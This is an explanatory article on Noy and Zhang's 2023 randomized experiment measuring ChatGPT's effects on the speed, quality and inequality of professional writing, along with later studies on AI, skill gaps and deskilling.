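# Whitney Zhang and the 2023 experiment on ChatGPT and professional writing

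## Whitney Zhang, Shakked Noy and the design of the experiment

Whitney Zhang is a labor economist and doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She studies how companies' decisions about technology and management affect their workers. In early 2023, she and Shakked Noy, a fellow doctoral student, ran one of the earliest experiments on how generative AI affects people's output at work. They gave professionals a series of writing tasks, let a random half of them use the chatbot ChatGPT, and compared the two halves. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reported that access to ChatGPT cut average writing time by 40%, raised graded quality by 18% and narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. The journal *Science* published the paper on July 14, 2023, following a working paper of the same title dated March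 10.

### The two economists

Zhang graduated from MIT in 2021 with a degree in mathematical economics and a minor in computer science. As an undergraduate, she worked as a research assistant to the MIT economists David Autor and Jon Gruber and spent a summer at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to her March 2023 CV. Her first publication, in *Economics Letters* in October 2022, was about commuting zones, the clusters of counties that economists treat as local labor markets in the United States. She drew new zones with an algorithm that groups counties so that commuting is heavy within each zone and light between zones.

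Autor became Zhang's primary doctoral advisor, according to MIT's 2025 profile of her, *Improving the workplace of the future*. He has headed the economics department since July 1, 2026 (Daniel, 2026, *David Autor named head of the Department of Economics*). In reporting the experiment, Zhang and Noy took their account of earlier automation partly from his papers. Zhang has also held a Work of the Future fellowship with a focus on generative AI, according to MIT's *Whitney Zhang*.

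Her later projects move away from chatbots. With Nathan Lazarus, another MIT doctoral student, she uses records from a payroll provider to study why employers give low-wage workers unpredictable hours. Becker Friedman Institute's *Nathan Lazarus* describes the work as a study of how firms decide how much hours vary from week to week and how much notice workers get. Administrative data has usually covered earnings but not hours, so earlier researchers had to survey workers to study such questions. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research funder, gave the project $15,000. Its *Determinants of Irregular Worker Schedules* (2025) lists among the project's aims measuring how schedules are affected by minimum wage laws and predictive scheduling laws, which regulate how employers set and change shifts. With Arjun Ramani, also a doctoral student at MIT, Zhang is examining whether the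 technology and management practices behind remote work also make it easier to move jobs abroad.

Zhang was probably still working on her doctorate in late 2026. Equitable Growth's *Whitney Zhang* and Blueprint Labs' *Whitney Zhang*, both undated, describe her as a PhD candidate at MIT and a research associate at Blueprint Labs, an MIT research group. She is not on the MIT Department of Economics' *Job Market Candidates 2025-2026*, the department's list of students looking for jobs that year.

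Noy studied economics, mathematics and philosophy at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, worked for two years as a research assistant to the labor economists Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer, and began his doctorate at MIT in 2022, according to his CV (Noy, 2025).

### The question

Earlier waves of automation mostly took over routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and assembly-line manufacturing, which follow explicit steps that a programmer could write out for a machine. Writing largely stayed with people because nobody could write out the steps for producing a persuasive press release or a tactful email. ChatGPT uses deep learning to pick up patterns from large amounts of text, so nobody has to specify the steps, and the user only has to describe the document.

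It was unclear how ChatGPT would affect people who write for a living, and Noy and Zhang used grant writers and marketers to illustrate the possibilities. A company might generate its grant applications with minimal human oversight and stop employing writers. Unemployment could then rise with little gain to the economy as a whole, because much of the effect would be to move income from workers to the owners of the technology. Alternatively, the chatbot might turn writers' ideas into rough drafts, a slow part of the job, so that they could produce more. Applications would then get cheaper, and if clients ordered more of them, employment and perhaps wages would rise. Inequality could fall if the tool helped weaker writers most by supplying skills they lacked, or rise if stronger writers gained more because they knew how to use it well.

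The economists Noy and Zhang measured whether people choose to use ChatGPT, how it changes their speed and quality, which of them benefit most, and how they feel about it. An experiment on individuals working alone online cannot determine what happens to wages or employment. The two economists also wanted to know how any gain came about. In the working paper, they distinguished substitution, where the AI does work in place of the person's own effort, from complementarity, where person and AI together produce more than either would alone. If there was complementarity, participants should spend real time editing or re-prompting, and their finished texts should score higher than unedited ChatGPT output. To test the second prediction, Noy and Zhang also gave their graders some raw ChatGPT output.

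### Participants and tasks

The experiment ran from January 27 to February 21, 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The 453 participants (444 in the March working paper) were college-educated professionals whom Noy and Zhang recruited on Prolific, a platform where people take part in online studies for pay. On average, they had spent about ten years in their occupations and earned roughly $70,000 a year. A little over 40% were managers and about a sixth were grant writers; the others were consultants, data analysts, marketers or human resource professionals. About 70% had heard of ChatGPT and 32% had tried it, and a group of professionals with so little experience of it would be hard to find now.

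Each participant completed two writing tasks from their own occupation, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. The tasks included press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails. Most participants said they had done similar work before and rated the tasks as realistic.

Noy and Zhang chose the tasks partly for practical reasons. Participants had to be able to understand the assignment from a short written description and finish it in one sitting. The economists also left out any requirement for factual accuracy. They thought asking people to look up one or two facts would feel artificial, and checking every assertion in an open-ended research task would have exceeded their budget for graders. They acknowledged that this made the test easy for ChatGPT, which in that version wrote fluently but was unreliable on facts.

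All participants did the first task without being offered AI. The economists then told a random half, the treatment group, to register for ChatGPT, showed them how to use it, and said they could use it on the second task if they found it useful. The control group registered for Overleaf, an online editor for the typesetting system LaTeX, so that both groups would spend similar time and effort signing up for something before the second task. Overleaf is of little help in writing a press release, and under 5% of the control group reported using it.

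ChatGPT was often overloaded in its first months, so Noy and Zhang kept the survey open mostly after 5 p.m. Eastern time, when the service was almost always up. In the treatment group, 92% managed to register.

While people worked, the survey software saved a copy of their text every minute. The economists used these copies to measure working time without relying on participants' memory, and to detect when a large block of text suddenly appeared, a likely sign of pasting from ChatGPT. After the second task, 30% of the treatment group saw their first text again and could use ChatGPT to edit or replace it. The economists surveyed all participants again two weeks and two months later.

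### Pay and grading

Participants received $10 plus a bonus of up to $14 that depended on the quality of their writing. They earned an average of $17 an hour, compared with a Prolific standard of $12. Without the quality bonus, they would have had good reason to paste in ChatGPT's first output and leave, and the experiment would have measured mostly their desire to finish.

How the bonus worked varied at random across participants, in both groups:

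| Scheme | Rule | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $1 for each grade point on each text | The basic case: two top grades of 7 earn $14 |
| Convex | As linear, plus $3 for a grade of 6 or 7 | Whether people still save time when excellent work pays much better |
| Fixed time | Exactly 15 minutes on each task | Whether ChatGPT raises quality when everyone spends the same time |

The main results come from the linear and convex schemes, which covered 80% of participants. The fixed-time arm is the cleanest test of what ChatGPT adds to a person's capacity, because nobody in it could trade quality for speed. But it included only about 90 people, and its two halves already differed somewhat in their first-task grades, so its results are a rough estimate at best.

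Three experienced professionals from the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7, without knowing which group it came from. They were told to treat it as something they had received at work, and they also graded its writing quality, content and originality separately. A grader earned $16 for a session of up to 14 texts, plus a bonus of up to $8 that depended on how closely their grades matched those of other graders reading the same texts. The bonus rewards attention, but it may also reward conventional judgments, since an unusual opinion lowers it even when the opinion is right.

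The graders still agreed only modestly. The correlation between two graders of the same text averaged 0.44, where 1 means that their grades rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no relation. With three graders at that level of correlation, averaging their grades raises the reliability to about 0.70, according to the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of pooled ratings. As long as the graders are blind, this disagreement does not favor either group, but it makes the estimates less precise and any one person's grade an unreliable measure of how well that person writes.

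### What supports the comparison

Random assignment is the most important part of the design because it makes the groups alike on average, including in traits that nobody measured. A difference that appears after the treatment group gets access to ChatGPT is therefore most likely due to that access. If Zhang and Noy had instead compared professionals who already used ChatGPT with those who did not, the users might have been quicker, keener or better with computers to begin with.

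The first task adds a measure of baseline performance, meaning how well each person did before getting AI. It lets the economists compare changes instead of levels:

effect = (second task − first task, treatment group) − (second task − first task, control group)

If average grades rose by 0.1 points in the control group and 0.8 in the treatment group, the estimated effect would be 0.7 points. The effects of practice and fatigue cancel out because both groups experienced them. Each grader's severity also cancels out because the calculation compares the marks that the same grader gave a participant's first and second texts. The economists then divided the effects by the standard deviation (SD) of the first-task results, a measure of their spread, to put minutes and grade points on a common scale.

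The first-task grade also identifies the weaker and stronger writers before any of them had help. Without it, the experiment could not show whether ChatGPT changed the inequality between them. Because grading is noisy, some people with a low first grade were competent writers who had harsh graders or a bad half hour, and they would tend to do better the second time with or without ChatGPT. Low scorers in the control group improve for the same reason, so only the extra improvement among low scorers in the treatment group counts as compression, a narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers on the same task.

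Noy and Zhang preregistered the study in the American Economic Association's public registry of randomized trials. Readers can compare the article with the registered plan, which makes it harder for researchers to test many outcomes and subgroups and publish only the favorable results, though preregistration doesn't correct flaws in the plan itself.

### Dropout, imbalance and ChatGPT in the control group

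Randomization protects a comparison only while the groups stay intact, but 11% of the treatment group dropped out, compared with 6% of the control group. If those who left found ChatGPT confusing, the results from those who stayed would make it look better than it is. Noy and Zhang replied that their design controls for performance on the first task and so should remove any influence of selective dropout. That claim goes a little far, because participants did the first task without AI, and their performance on it doesn't show who would have struggled with a chatbot.

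Their other, stronger answer was to calculate Lee bounds, a method that assumes the worst about the missing people, and the main results held up. Because 94% of the control group remained but only 89% of the ChatGPT group, the method discards about 5% of the control group, first from the top of the results and then from the bottom, and recalculates the effect each time. The true effect for people who would have stayed in either group should lie between the two estimates, provided that the ChatGPT step didn't cause anyone to stay who would otherwise have left.

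The groups also differed slightly at the start. The economists compared 13 characteristics and found notable differences in two. In the treatment group, 96% had a job and 11% worked in human resources, compared with 91% and 6% in the control group. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences among 13 at the loose 10% significance threshold that the article includes. The groups were close on the most important measures. First-task times were 26.6 minutes for the treatment group and 26.1 for the control group, and first-task grades were 3.77 and 3.63. Adjusting for employment status and occupation did not change the conclusions.

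Between 10 and 20% of the control group used ChatGPT despite their assignment, judging by their own reports or the snapshots, and a fifth of the treatment group chose not to use it. The experiment therefore compared a group in which 80% used ChatGPT with one in which up to 20% did, a gap of at least 60 percentage points. Because this overlap reduces the measured difference, Noy and Zhang called their main estimates lower bounds on the effect of using ChatGPT.

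They also reported a correction, two-stage least squares, which in its simplest form divides the difference in results by the difference in use. If access saved 10 minutes on average and raised use by 65 percentage points, the saving for people whose use depended on their assignment would be 10 ÷ 0.65, or about 15 minutes. The correction assumes that offering ChatGPT affected people's work only by getting them to use it. This seems reasonable because the control group had a sign-up task of its own.

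## What the experiment found about speed, quality and gaps between writers

Participants who could use ChatGPT spent an average of 17 minutes on their second task, compared with 27 minutes in the control group. Their texts also received higher grades, averaging 4.5 out of 7 compared with 3.8. Quality improved mainly among people whose first texts had been weak, which narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. But most people who used ChatGPT handed in its text with few or no changes, so the narrower gap is poor evidence that anyone became a better writer.

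### Speed and quality

The groups' average times differ by 10 minutes, but Noy and Zhang estimated a saving of 11 minutes, or 40% of the control group's average, because they compared how much each person's time changed between the two tasks. This saving equals 0.75 standard deviations (SD). They reported an effect on grades of 0.41 SD in their main chart and 0.45 SD in the text. The working paper had 0.45 in both places, so the number in the text may be left over from that version. The discrepancy matters little, since the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.23 to 0.59 SD. The treatment group had already scored about 0.15 points higher on the first task, so the 0.7-point gap on the second probably slightly overstates what ChatGPT added.

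Speed and quality improved together, although people who hurry usually write worse. In the working paper, Noy and Zhang combined the two by measuring productivity as earnings per minute. At $1 per grade point, the average text earned a bonus of about 14 cents per minute of work in the control group and about 27 cents in the treatment group.

The graders' separate marks for writing quality, content and originality rose by similar amounts. Participants reported their own times, but the minute-by-minute copies of their texts gave nearly the same result. People saved about as much time under the convex scheme, which paid extra for top grades. They either doubted that more work would raise their grade or didn't think the money was worth the effort.

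These averages understate ChatGPT's effect on the people who used it, because not everyone followed their assignment. Dividing the 11 minutes by the difference in use between the groups, 60 to 70 percentage points, gives a saving of 16 to 18 minutes for people who used ChatGPT only because they were offered it. The same calculation gives an effect on grades of 0.6 to 0.7 SD. Within the treatment group, Noy and Zhang found no relation between choosing to use ChatGPT and salary, experience or first-task grade.

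In the arm that fixed working time at 15 minutes per task, access to ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 SD. This is close to the main estimate, but the arm was too small for the result to be statistically significant. The limit also left control writers with little more than half the time people normally took, which may have made a fast drafting tool unusually valuable. The main results are better evidence that ChatGPT improved the texts themselves, because the treatment group earned higher grades even though it spent less time.

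At the end, some participants saw their first text again. They had already finished it, so ChatGPT could no longer save them time. Of these participants, 19% replaced the text with ChatGPT's version and 17% used ChatGPT to edit it. Noy and Zhang took this as a sign that people valued the chatbot for quality as well as speed. Nearly two-thirds left their text unchanged, though some of them may simply have wanted to finish the survey.

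### The gap between weaker and stronger writers

In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second. Each extra point a grader gave on the first task predicted 0.41 extra points from the same grader on the second. In the treatment group, it predicted only 0.14.

Take two writers whose first texts received a 2 and a 6, a gap of 4 points. The predicted gap on the second task is:

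- without access to ChatGPT: 4 × 0.41 = about 1.7 points
- with access to ChatGPT: 4 × 0.14 = about 0.6 points

The gap shrinks substantially even without ChatGPT because the grades are noisy, so only the further drop from 1.7 to 0.6 points counts as compression. Given the confidence interval for the difference between the groups, the true size of that further drop for this pair could be from about 0.6 to 1.6 points.

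Noy and Zhang call 0.41 and 0.14 correlations, but they are regression slopes. A slope is the predicted change in the second grade for each point on the first. A correlation measures how closely the two grades follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two are related as follows:

slope = correlation × (SD of second-task grades ÷ SD of first-task grades)

If ChatGPT kept the writers in the same order but shrank every gap between them to a fifth of its size, the slope would be 0.2 and the correlation would be 1. A slope of 0.14 could therefore mean that ChatGPT changed the writers' order or only that it moved them closer together. The slope is more useful than the correlation for measuring how much the gaps shrank, because it gives the gap in grade points.

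The gap in quality narrowed because weaker writers improved. With ChatGPT, people with low grades on the first task gained 1 to 2 points, though they would have gained part of that without AI. People with high first grades stayed at about the same level. Both groups saved about 10 minutes.

### How much of the narrowing was copied text

In the treatment group, 33% said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited, and 53% said they had edited it first. These are presumably percentages of the people who used ChatGPT, since they add up to 86% and only 80% of the group used it. Those who reported editing were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after a large block of text appeared, and most were active for no more than 2 minutes. Noy and Zhang read the texts and found mostly superficial changes, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence.

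Editing did not seem to help, either. People who worked longer after pasting did not get higher grades. This is weak evidence on its own, because people may spend longer on drafts that need more repair, which would hide any benefit. Stronger evidence is that participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than raw ChatGPT output, which the graders also marked. In the working paper, Noy and Zhang reported that this was true even under the convex scheme, where a better text could earn much more.

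A reanalysis of a different experiment is consistent with this result. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used response time as a stand-in for the effort people put into modifying ChatGPT's answers. They found no significant relation between response time and the creativity of the answers.

If weak and strong writers submit text from the same source, their grades will converge. As a rough calculation, suppose that everyone who used ChatGPT submitted its text, so that their first grade no longer predicted their second. Among the 20% of the treatment group who didn't use it, each point on the first task would still predict 0.41 points on the second. Because the choice to use ChatGPT was unrelated to first-task grades, the slope for the whole group would be about 0.2 × 0.41, or 0.08. Noy and Zhang measured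 a slope of 0.14, and the difference is well within the margin of error, so copying alone could explain nearly all of the narrowing of the gap between writers.

In *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of research on AI and employment, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues similarly suggest that this behavior, which they call "passive pasting," may account for much of the narrowing of gaps between writers in experiments with simple writing tasks. They also warn that it may point to chatbots replacing workers instead of lasting gains in skill. An employer might not need the person who pastes a chatbot's text if the text is good enough unedited.

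For a client who only wants a decent press release, the smaller gap in quality between writers is real, whoever wrote the text. Noy and Zhang didn't give participants a third task without ChatGPT, so they could not test whether the gap would stay smaller without it or whether weaker writers had learned anything from using it.

Another result in the working paper fits the copying explanation. Noy and Zhang tested whether ChatGPT was especially useful to people with good ideas who struggle to put them into words. They identified such people by asking participants to rank their own skills in communication, problem solving and creativity, and separately by comparing each person's mark for writing quality with their overall grade. Neither group gained notably more than other participants. These people should have benefited most if ChatGPT had mainly polished users' own ideas, but not necessarily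 if it supplied the ideas as well as the prose.

Participants' own accounts suggest they were somewhat more involved in the writing than the saved copies of their texts indicate. Without ChatGPT, they reported spending about a quarter of their time on brainstorming, half on a rough draft and a quarter on editing. With it, the share for drafting fell by more than half and the share for editing more than doubled. In a 17-minute task, that would mean over 8 minutes of editing, compared with about 3 minutes in the saved copies. Participants may have counted time spent reading the draft or rewording their prompts, neither of which would change the text in the survey window.

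### Differences between the two versions

Several results changed between the working paper and the article that Noy and Zhang published in *Science* four months later.

| Result | Working paper | *Science* article |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 444 | 453 |
| Time saved | 10 minutes (37%) | 11 minutes (40%) |
| Second-task points per first-task point, control group | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Second-task points per first-task point, treatment group | 0.25 | 0.14 |
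| Effect on grades with time fixed at 15 minutes | 0.39 SD | 0.33 SD |
| Reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited | 68% | 33% |
| Conclusion about workers | ChatGPT largely substitutes for their effort, which could reduce demand for them | Unclear whether it will displace or augment them |

The slopes differ between the working paper and the article largely because Noy and Zhang changed their method. In the working paper, they averaged each text's grades before comparing the two tasks, while in the article they compared individual graders' marks. Averages contain less noise, so they predict later grades better. With the earlier method, a 4-point gap between writers predicts a later gap of about 2 points without ChatGPT and 1 point with it, a reduction of half. With the later method, the reduction is about two-thirds.

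The fall from 68% to 33% is harder to explain. If both numbers refer to people who used ChatGPT, they correspond to roughly 118 and 57 participants, and nine additional people can't account for a drop of about 60. Noy and Zhang give no reason for the change in the article's main text, which refers readers to the supplementary materials for details of the editing analysis. They may have sorted the answers differently, for example by moving people who had changed only a few words into the group that edited. That would fit the other evidence, which hardly changed. In both versions, people spent about 3 minutes on the text after pasting it, and their grades were no higher than those for ChatGPT's raw output. Both percentages call for caution, and the comparison with raw output deserves more weight.

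In the article, Noy and Zhang still wrote that almost everyone had submitted unedited or lightly edited text, and that ChatGPT had directly replaced people's effort. But they no longer concluded from this that demand for workers would fall. They weighed the substitution against the fact that people could finish their tasks much faster, and left the outcome open. This position is easier to defend, because a tool can write most of a press release and still leave its user with plenty to do, depending on how many press releases clients want and what else the job involves.

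### Enjoyment, beliefs about AI and use at work

People enjoyed the second task more when they had access to ChatGPT, by about 0.5 SD. They also felt slightly more capable while doing it, which is a little surprising given how much of the work the chatbot was doing, although that difference of 0.19 SD was not quite statistically significant. But in the working paper, Noy and Zhang found no difference between the groups in overall job satisfaction two weeks later.

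Using ChatGPT made people more worried and more hopeful about AI. Worry that it would replace workers in their occupation rose by 0.27 SD, and optimism that it would make those workers more productive rose by 0.38 SD. Their overall view of future AI became more positive by 0.21 SD. All three differences had disappeared two weeks later. Noy and Zhang saw them as short-lived reactions to a first encounter with ChatGPT, and noted that the control group may also have caught up as ChatGPT became famous in early 2023.

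Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the treatment group said they had used ChatGPT in their job during the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the shares were 42% and 27%. Use had risen in both groups, but the gap had barely narrowed. Noy and Zhang concluded that a simple lack of knowledge of the tool or experience with it kept many people from using it. These figures are self-reported, but response rates were high, at 92% after two weeks and 83% after two months, and did not differ between the groups.

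Two weeks after the experiment, people who used ChatGPT in their jobs rated its usefulness there 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. They used it for tasks such as recommendation letters, replies to customers and rough drafts of emails. About a third of nonusers did not find it useful in their job, another third did not know about it or had no account, and the rest either worked where it was banned or usually found it unavailable during the day.

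### Limitations and the authors' replies

Noy and Zhang expected ChatGPT to save less time in real jobs than in their experiment, partly because nobody in the experiment had to check whether the texts were true. They argued that the gains were large enough that ChatGPT would still be useful in many cases even with checking, and that newer versions made fewer errors and could sometimes look facts up. Noy made the same point about the size of the gains in MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, but accepted that fact-checking and writing prompts would reduce them. The net saving depends on the document, since a user who saves 16 minutes on a draft loses time overall if checking it takes 20.

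The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, and participants could describe them in a short prompt. Real assignments are often vaguer, and part of the work is deciding what to write. Noy and Zhang speculated that people might handle such assignments by going back and forth with ChatGPT, which would make the person's contribution more important. That is plausible, but their participants did very little of this, perhaps because they had no reason to on these tasks.

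The lack of company-specific knowledge is probably the most serious of the limitations, because participants raised it themselves. About a quarter of those who answered the two-week survey did not use ChatGPT and did not find it useful, and most of them said it lacked knowledge of their customers, products or company. Noy and Zhang answered that users could put such details into their prompts and that organizations might build customized models. They also pointed to the many participants who already found it useful at work. Adding details to prompts takes up some of the time the chatbot saves.

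The pay was also unusual. Bonuses for each text encouraged participants to work quickly and write something any grader would like. Office workers depend more on promotions and on keeping their jobs, so they may do better by showing visible effort or developing a personal style, and ChatGPT does not help much with either. Noy and Zhang answered that they needed some way to make anonymous people online take the tasks seriously.

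Noy and Zhang guessed that the direct gains would be somewhat smaller in the real economy than in the experiment, and that people and ChatGPT would complement each other more. Their follow-up survey gives some support to the first guess, since users rated the chatbot lower at work. The experiment did not support the second, because participants' editing did not raise their grades. Noy and Zhang based that guess on how they expected people to handle harder tasks.

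## What later experiments say about AI and gaps between workers

Most later studies have found, as Noy and Zhang did, that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies that measured this. AI narrowed the gap in seven: Noy and Zhang's experiment and studies of ad copywriting, legal work, coding, consulting, customer support and taxi driving. It widened the gap in three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. The tally is only a rough guide, because it gives small and large effects the same weight and the ten jobs are not a representative sample of the economy.

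### Customer support and Kenyan entrepreneurs

The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the rollout of an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) that the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents gained 30 to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. The agents were doing their real jobs, so the result is more realistic than Noy and Zhang's. But Benzell and Myers classify the study as a natural experiment, not a randomized trial, so the comparison is somewhat less secure.

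In Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice and found no significant average effect on revenues or profits. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained, but those who had been doing badly did worse than they would have without the assistant. One plausible reason is that entrepreneurs have to choose which advice to follow, and those with struggling businesses may choose badly.

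*The Economist* suggested in June 2025 that the effect depends on task complexity, with weaker workers gaining on simple tasks and stronger workers on complex ones. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that novices usually gained more on simple tasks, but the evidence on complex tasks was mixed. The review called a task complex if it scored high on at least three of four measures: the knowledge required, the clarity of the goal, how far the parts depend on each other, and how much context is needed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so a count of published results probably overstates how often AI narrows the gaps between workers in professional work.

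Studies of the same occupation can also disagree about who gains most from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite two studies of software developers. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that an AI coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26%, with larger effects for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues used data on more than 160,000 developers and found that experienced ones got most of the gains.

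### Why the gap can narrow and then widen

Benzell and Myers argue that the result depends on how AI's ability compares with the workers' and on whether people who are good at one part of a job are also good at the others. In the simplest version of their model, a job has two tasks:

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

The tasks are complements, meaning that skill at one is worth more to a person who is also good at the other. When AI becomes available for task 1, workers use it only if it is better than they are:

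output with AI = √(the higher of own skill and AI's skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

Suppose that a strong worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks and a weak worker has a skill of 1 at both.

| AI's skill at task 1 | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Until AI's skill passes 4, only the weak worker benefits, and the gap falls from 3 to 2. Above 4, both workers use AI for task 1, and the strong worker gains more from each further improvement because they are four times as good at task 2. By the last row, the gap is larger than it was without AI.

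The ratio of the two outputs falls from 4 to 2 and stays there, because the workers now differ only at task 2. Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the gap between the outputs, which falls and then rises. They note that other common measures, such as the Gini coefficient, divide the gap by a measure of total output. By those measures, inequality in this example falls by almost half and never rises again. Anyone who claims that better AI will widen inequality between workers therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

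The model gives different results when workers are specialists. For example, an analyst with a skill of 9 at analysis and 1 at writing has an output of 3, and a writer with a skill of 1 at analysis and 4 at writing has an output of 2. AI with a skill of 4 at analysis raises the writer's output to 4 and leaves the analyst's at 3. The gap is still 1, but the writer is now ahead, which a researcher who looked only at the gap's size would miss. If the AI instead had a skill of 4 at writing and did that task, the analyst's output would rise to 6 and the writer's would stay at 2.

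Benzell and Myers tentatively suggest that most experiments have found that AI narrows gaps between workers because the AI was better than the weakest workers but not the best, and because cognitive skills tend to go together. In US survey data on 1,618 people, verbal and math SAT scores had a correlation of 0.61. Skills may be less closely related inside a single company. If companies hire people of similar overall ability, a colleague who is better at analysis will often be worse at writing, since someone better at both would probably work at a stronger company. The same AI tool could therefore narrow gaps in an experiment on strangers recruited online but not among colleagues in one office.

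The model assumes that workers know how good AI is and use it only when it helps, so nobody in the model can lose from having access. The model therefore cannot explain the losses in Kenya. Benzell and Myers acknowledge such cases and suggest that the people involved misjudged the technology.

### People with more and less education

All of Noy and Zhang's participants had been to college, so their experiment could not show whether AI narrows the gap between people with different levels of education. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues tested this on 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. The higher-education group had completed more than half of a university or other postsecondary degree. The lower-education group had finished high school but completed less than half of such a degree, or had never started one.

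Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. They had to work out the cause from several sources of information and write a reply proposing a solution. Half the participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the rest worked without it. The best performers earned about $18 in supermarket gift cards for roughly 20 minutes of work, which is more than 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage.

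AI raised scores by 1.24 SD in the lower-education group and 0.83 SD in the higher-education group. The gap between the groups was about three-quarters smaller with AI (0.139 SD) than without it (0.548 SD). These effects are much larger than Noy and Zhang's, though the tasks and participants differ too much for a direct comparison. In the chat logs, the lower-education group got a lot of help from the assistant, while the higher-education group used it somewhat better, for example by writing more detailed prompts.

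Cruces and colleagues then removed the assistant and asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem and recall facts about the case. In the lower-education group, people who had used AI did about 0.17 SD better than those who had not. In the higher-education group, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Among people who had used AI, the education gap was now 0.200 SD, so part of the higher-education group's advantage had returned.

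This gap comes from different questions, so it isn't comparable with the original 0.548 SD. Judging by the two groups' gains, the gap on these questions was probably somewhat under 0.37 SD among people who had never had AI. The lower-education group therefore seems to have kept some of its relative gain. But the questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same case, so they tested people's understanding of that case, not whether they would solve the next problem better.

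People who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task even if they put in little effort. On the follow-up questions, which participants answered without AI, heavy users did substantially better only if they had also worked hard. Participants chose how hard to work, so some of this difference may be because those who worked hard were more capable or motivated.

### The patent lawyers

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed patent lawyers for three months instead of 20 minutes. Zhang's advisor David Autor and Tanya Rodchenko of Google presented the results in October 2026 in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* Patent law suits the question because a patent's wording determines what it protects, and lawyers need years of practice to write and check that wording well.

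The trial enrolled 133 lawyers at 11 US firms that draft patents for Google. The treatment group of 90 received InFlow, an unreleased Google tool that could rewrite passages, comment on drafts and find inconsistencies. The control group of 43 kept using their usual legal software. These details come from Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper.

The lawyers drafted patents from an imaginary inventor's notes and drawings after about 10 days and again after about 90. The treatment group could use InFlow. At the end, everyone also corrected a patent draft full of errors without AI. Attorneys at a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had used the tool.

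| Task | AI allowed | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, about day 10 | Treatment group only | +0.34 SD |
| Drafting, about day 90 | Treatment group only | +0.38 SD |
| Correcting a draft, about day 90 | Nobody | +0.45 SD for seniors; no average gain for juniors |

Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) gained most in drafting. Their scores on the unaided task became more spread out, with more good and more poor results. Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

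The finding about juniors is weaker than that phrase suggests. Only 24 juniors completed the unaided task, 17 from the treatment group and 7 from the control group. If scores in both groups had a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error for that comparison would be roughly 0.9 SD. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, or lost a good deal, without the trial detecting it. There is better evidence that AI did not damage lawyers' judgment overall. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that the treatment group as a whole scored 0.32 SD higher than the control group on the unaided task.

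The unaided task also measured reviewing, which is closer to seniors' normal work. Nobody in the treatment group had to draft a patent without AI, so the trial cannot show whether juniors became better or worse at drafting on their own. The draft that everyone corrected was AI-generated, and lawyers who had spent three months checking a chatbot's writing may have learned to spot its typical mistakes, a useful skill but narrower than legal judgment.

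Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. Lichtenberg reports that Google ran the study, paid for it and employed all of Autor's co-authors. A company would not choose to advertise the mixed result for juniors, and outsiders did the blind grading, but an independent replication would help.

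### Better output and greater skill

Noy and Zhang measured people's output with ChatGPT, not their skill without it. That skill matters when the tool is unavailable, when someone has to catch its mistakes, or when a junior employee needs to grow into a senior role. To measure that skill, an experiment has to take the tool away.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. ChatGPT raised their scores by 49 percentage points on coding problems, 20 on statistics problems and 17 on prediction problems. Afterwards, they answered technical questions without it no better than the control group, and they were worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while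 it is on.

AI assistance can also leave people worse off. Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 high-school students practice math. A chatbot that could supply answers raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, students who had used it scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A tutor designed to make students work through the problem raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores, according to Tsipursky's *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026).

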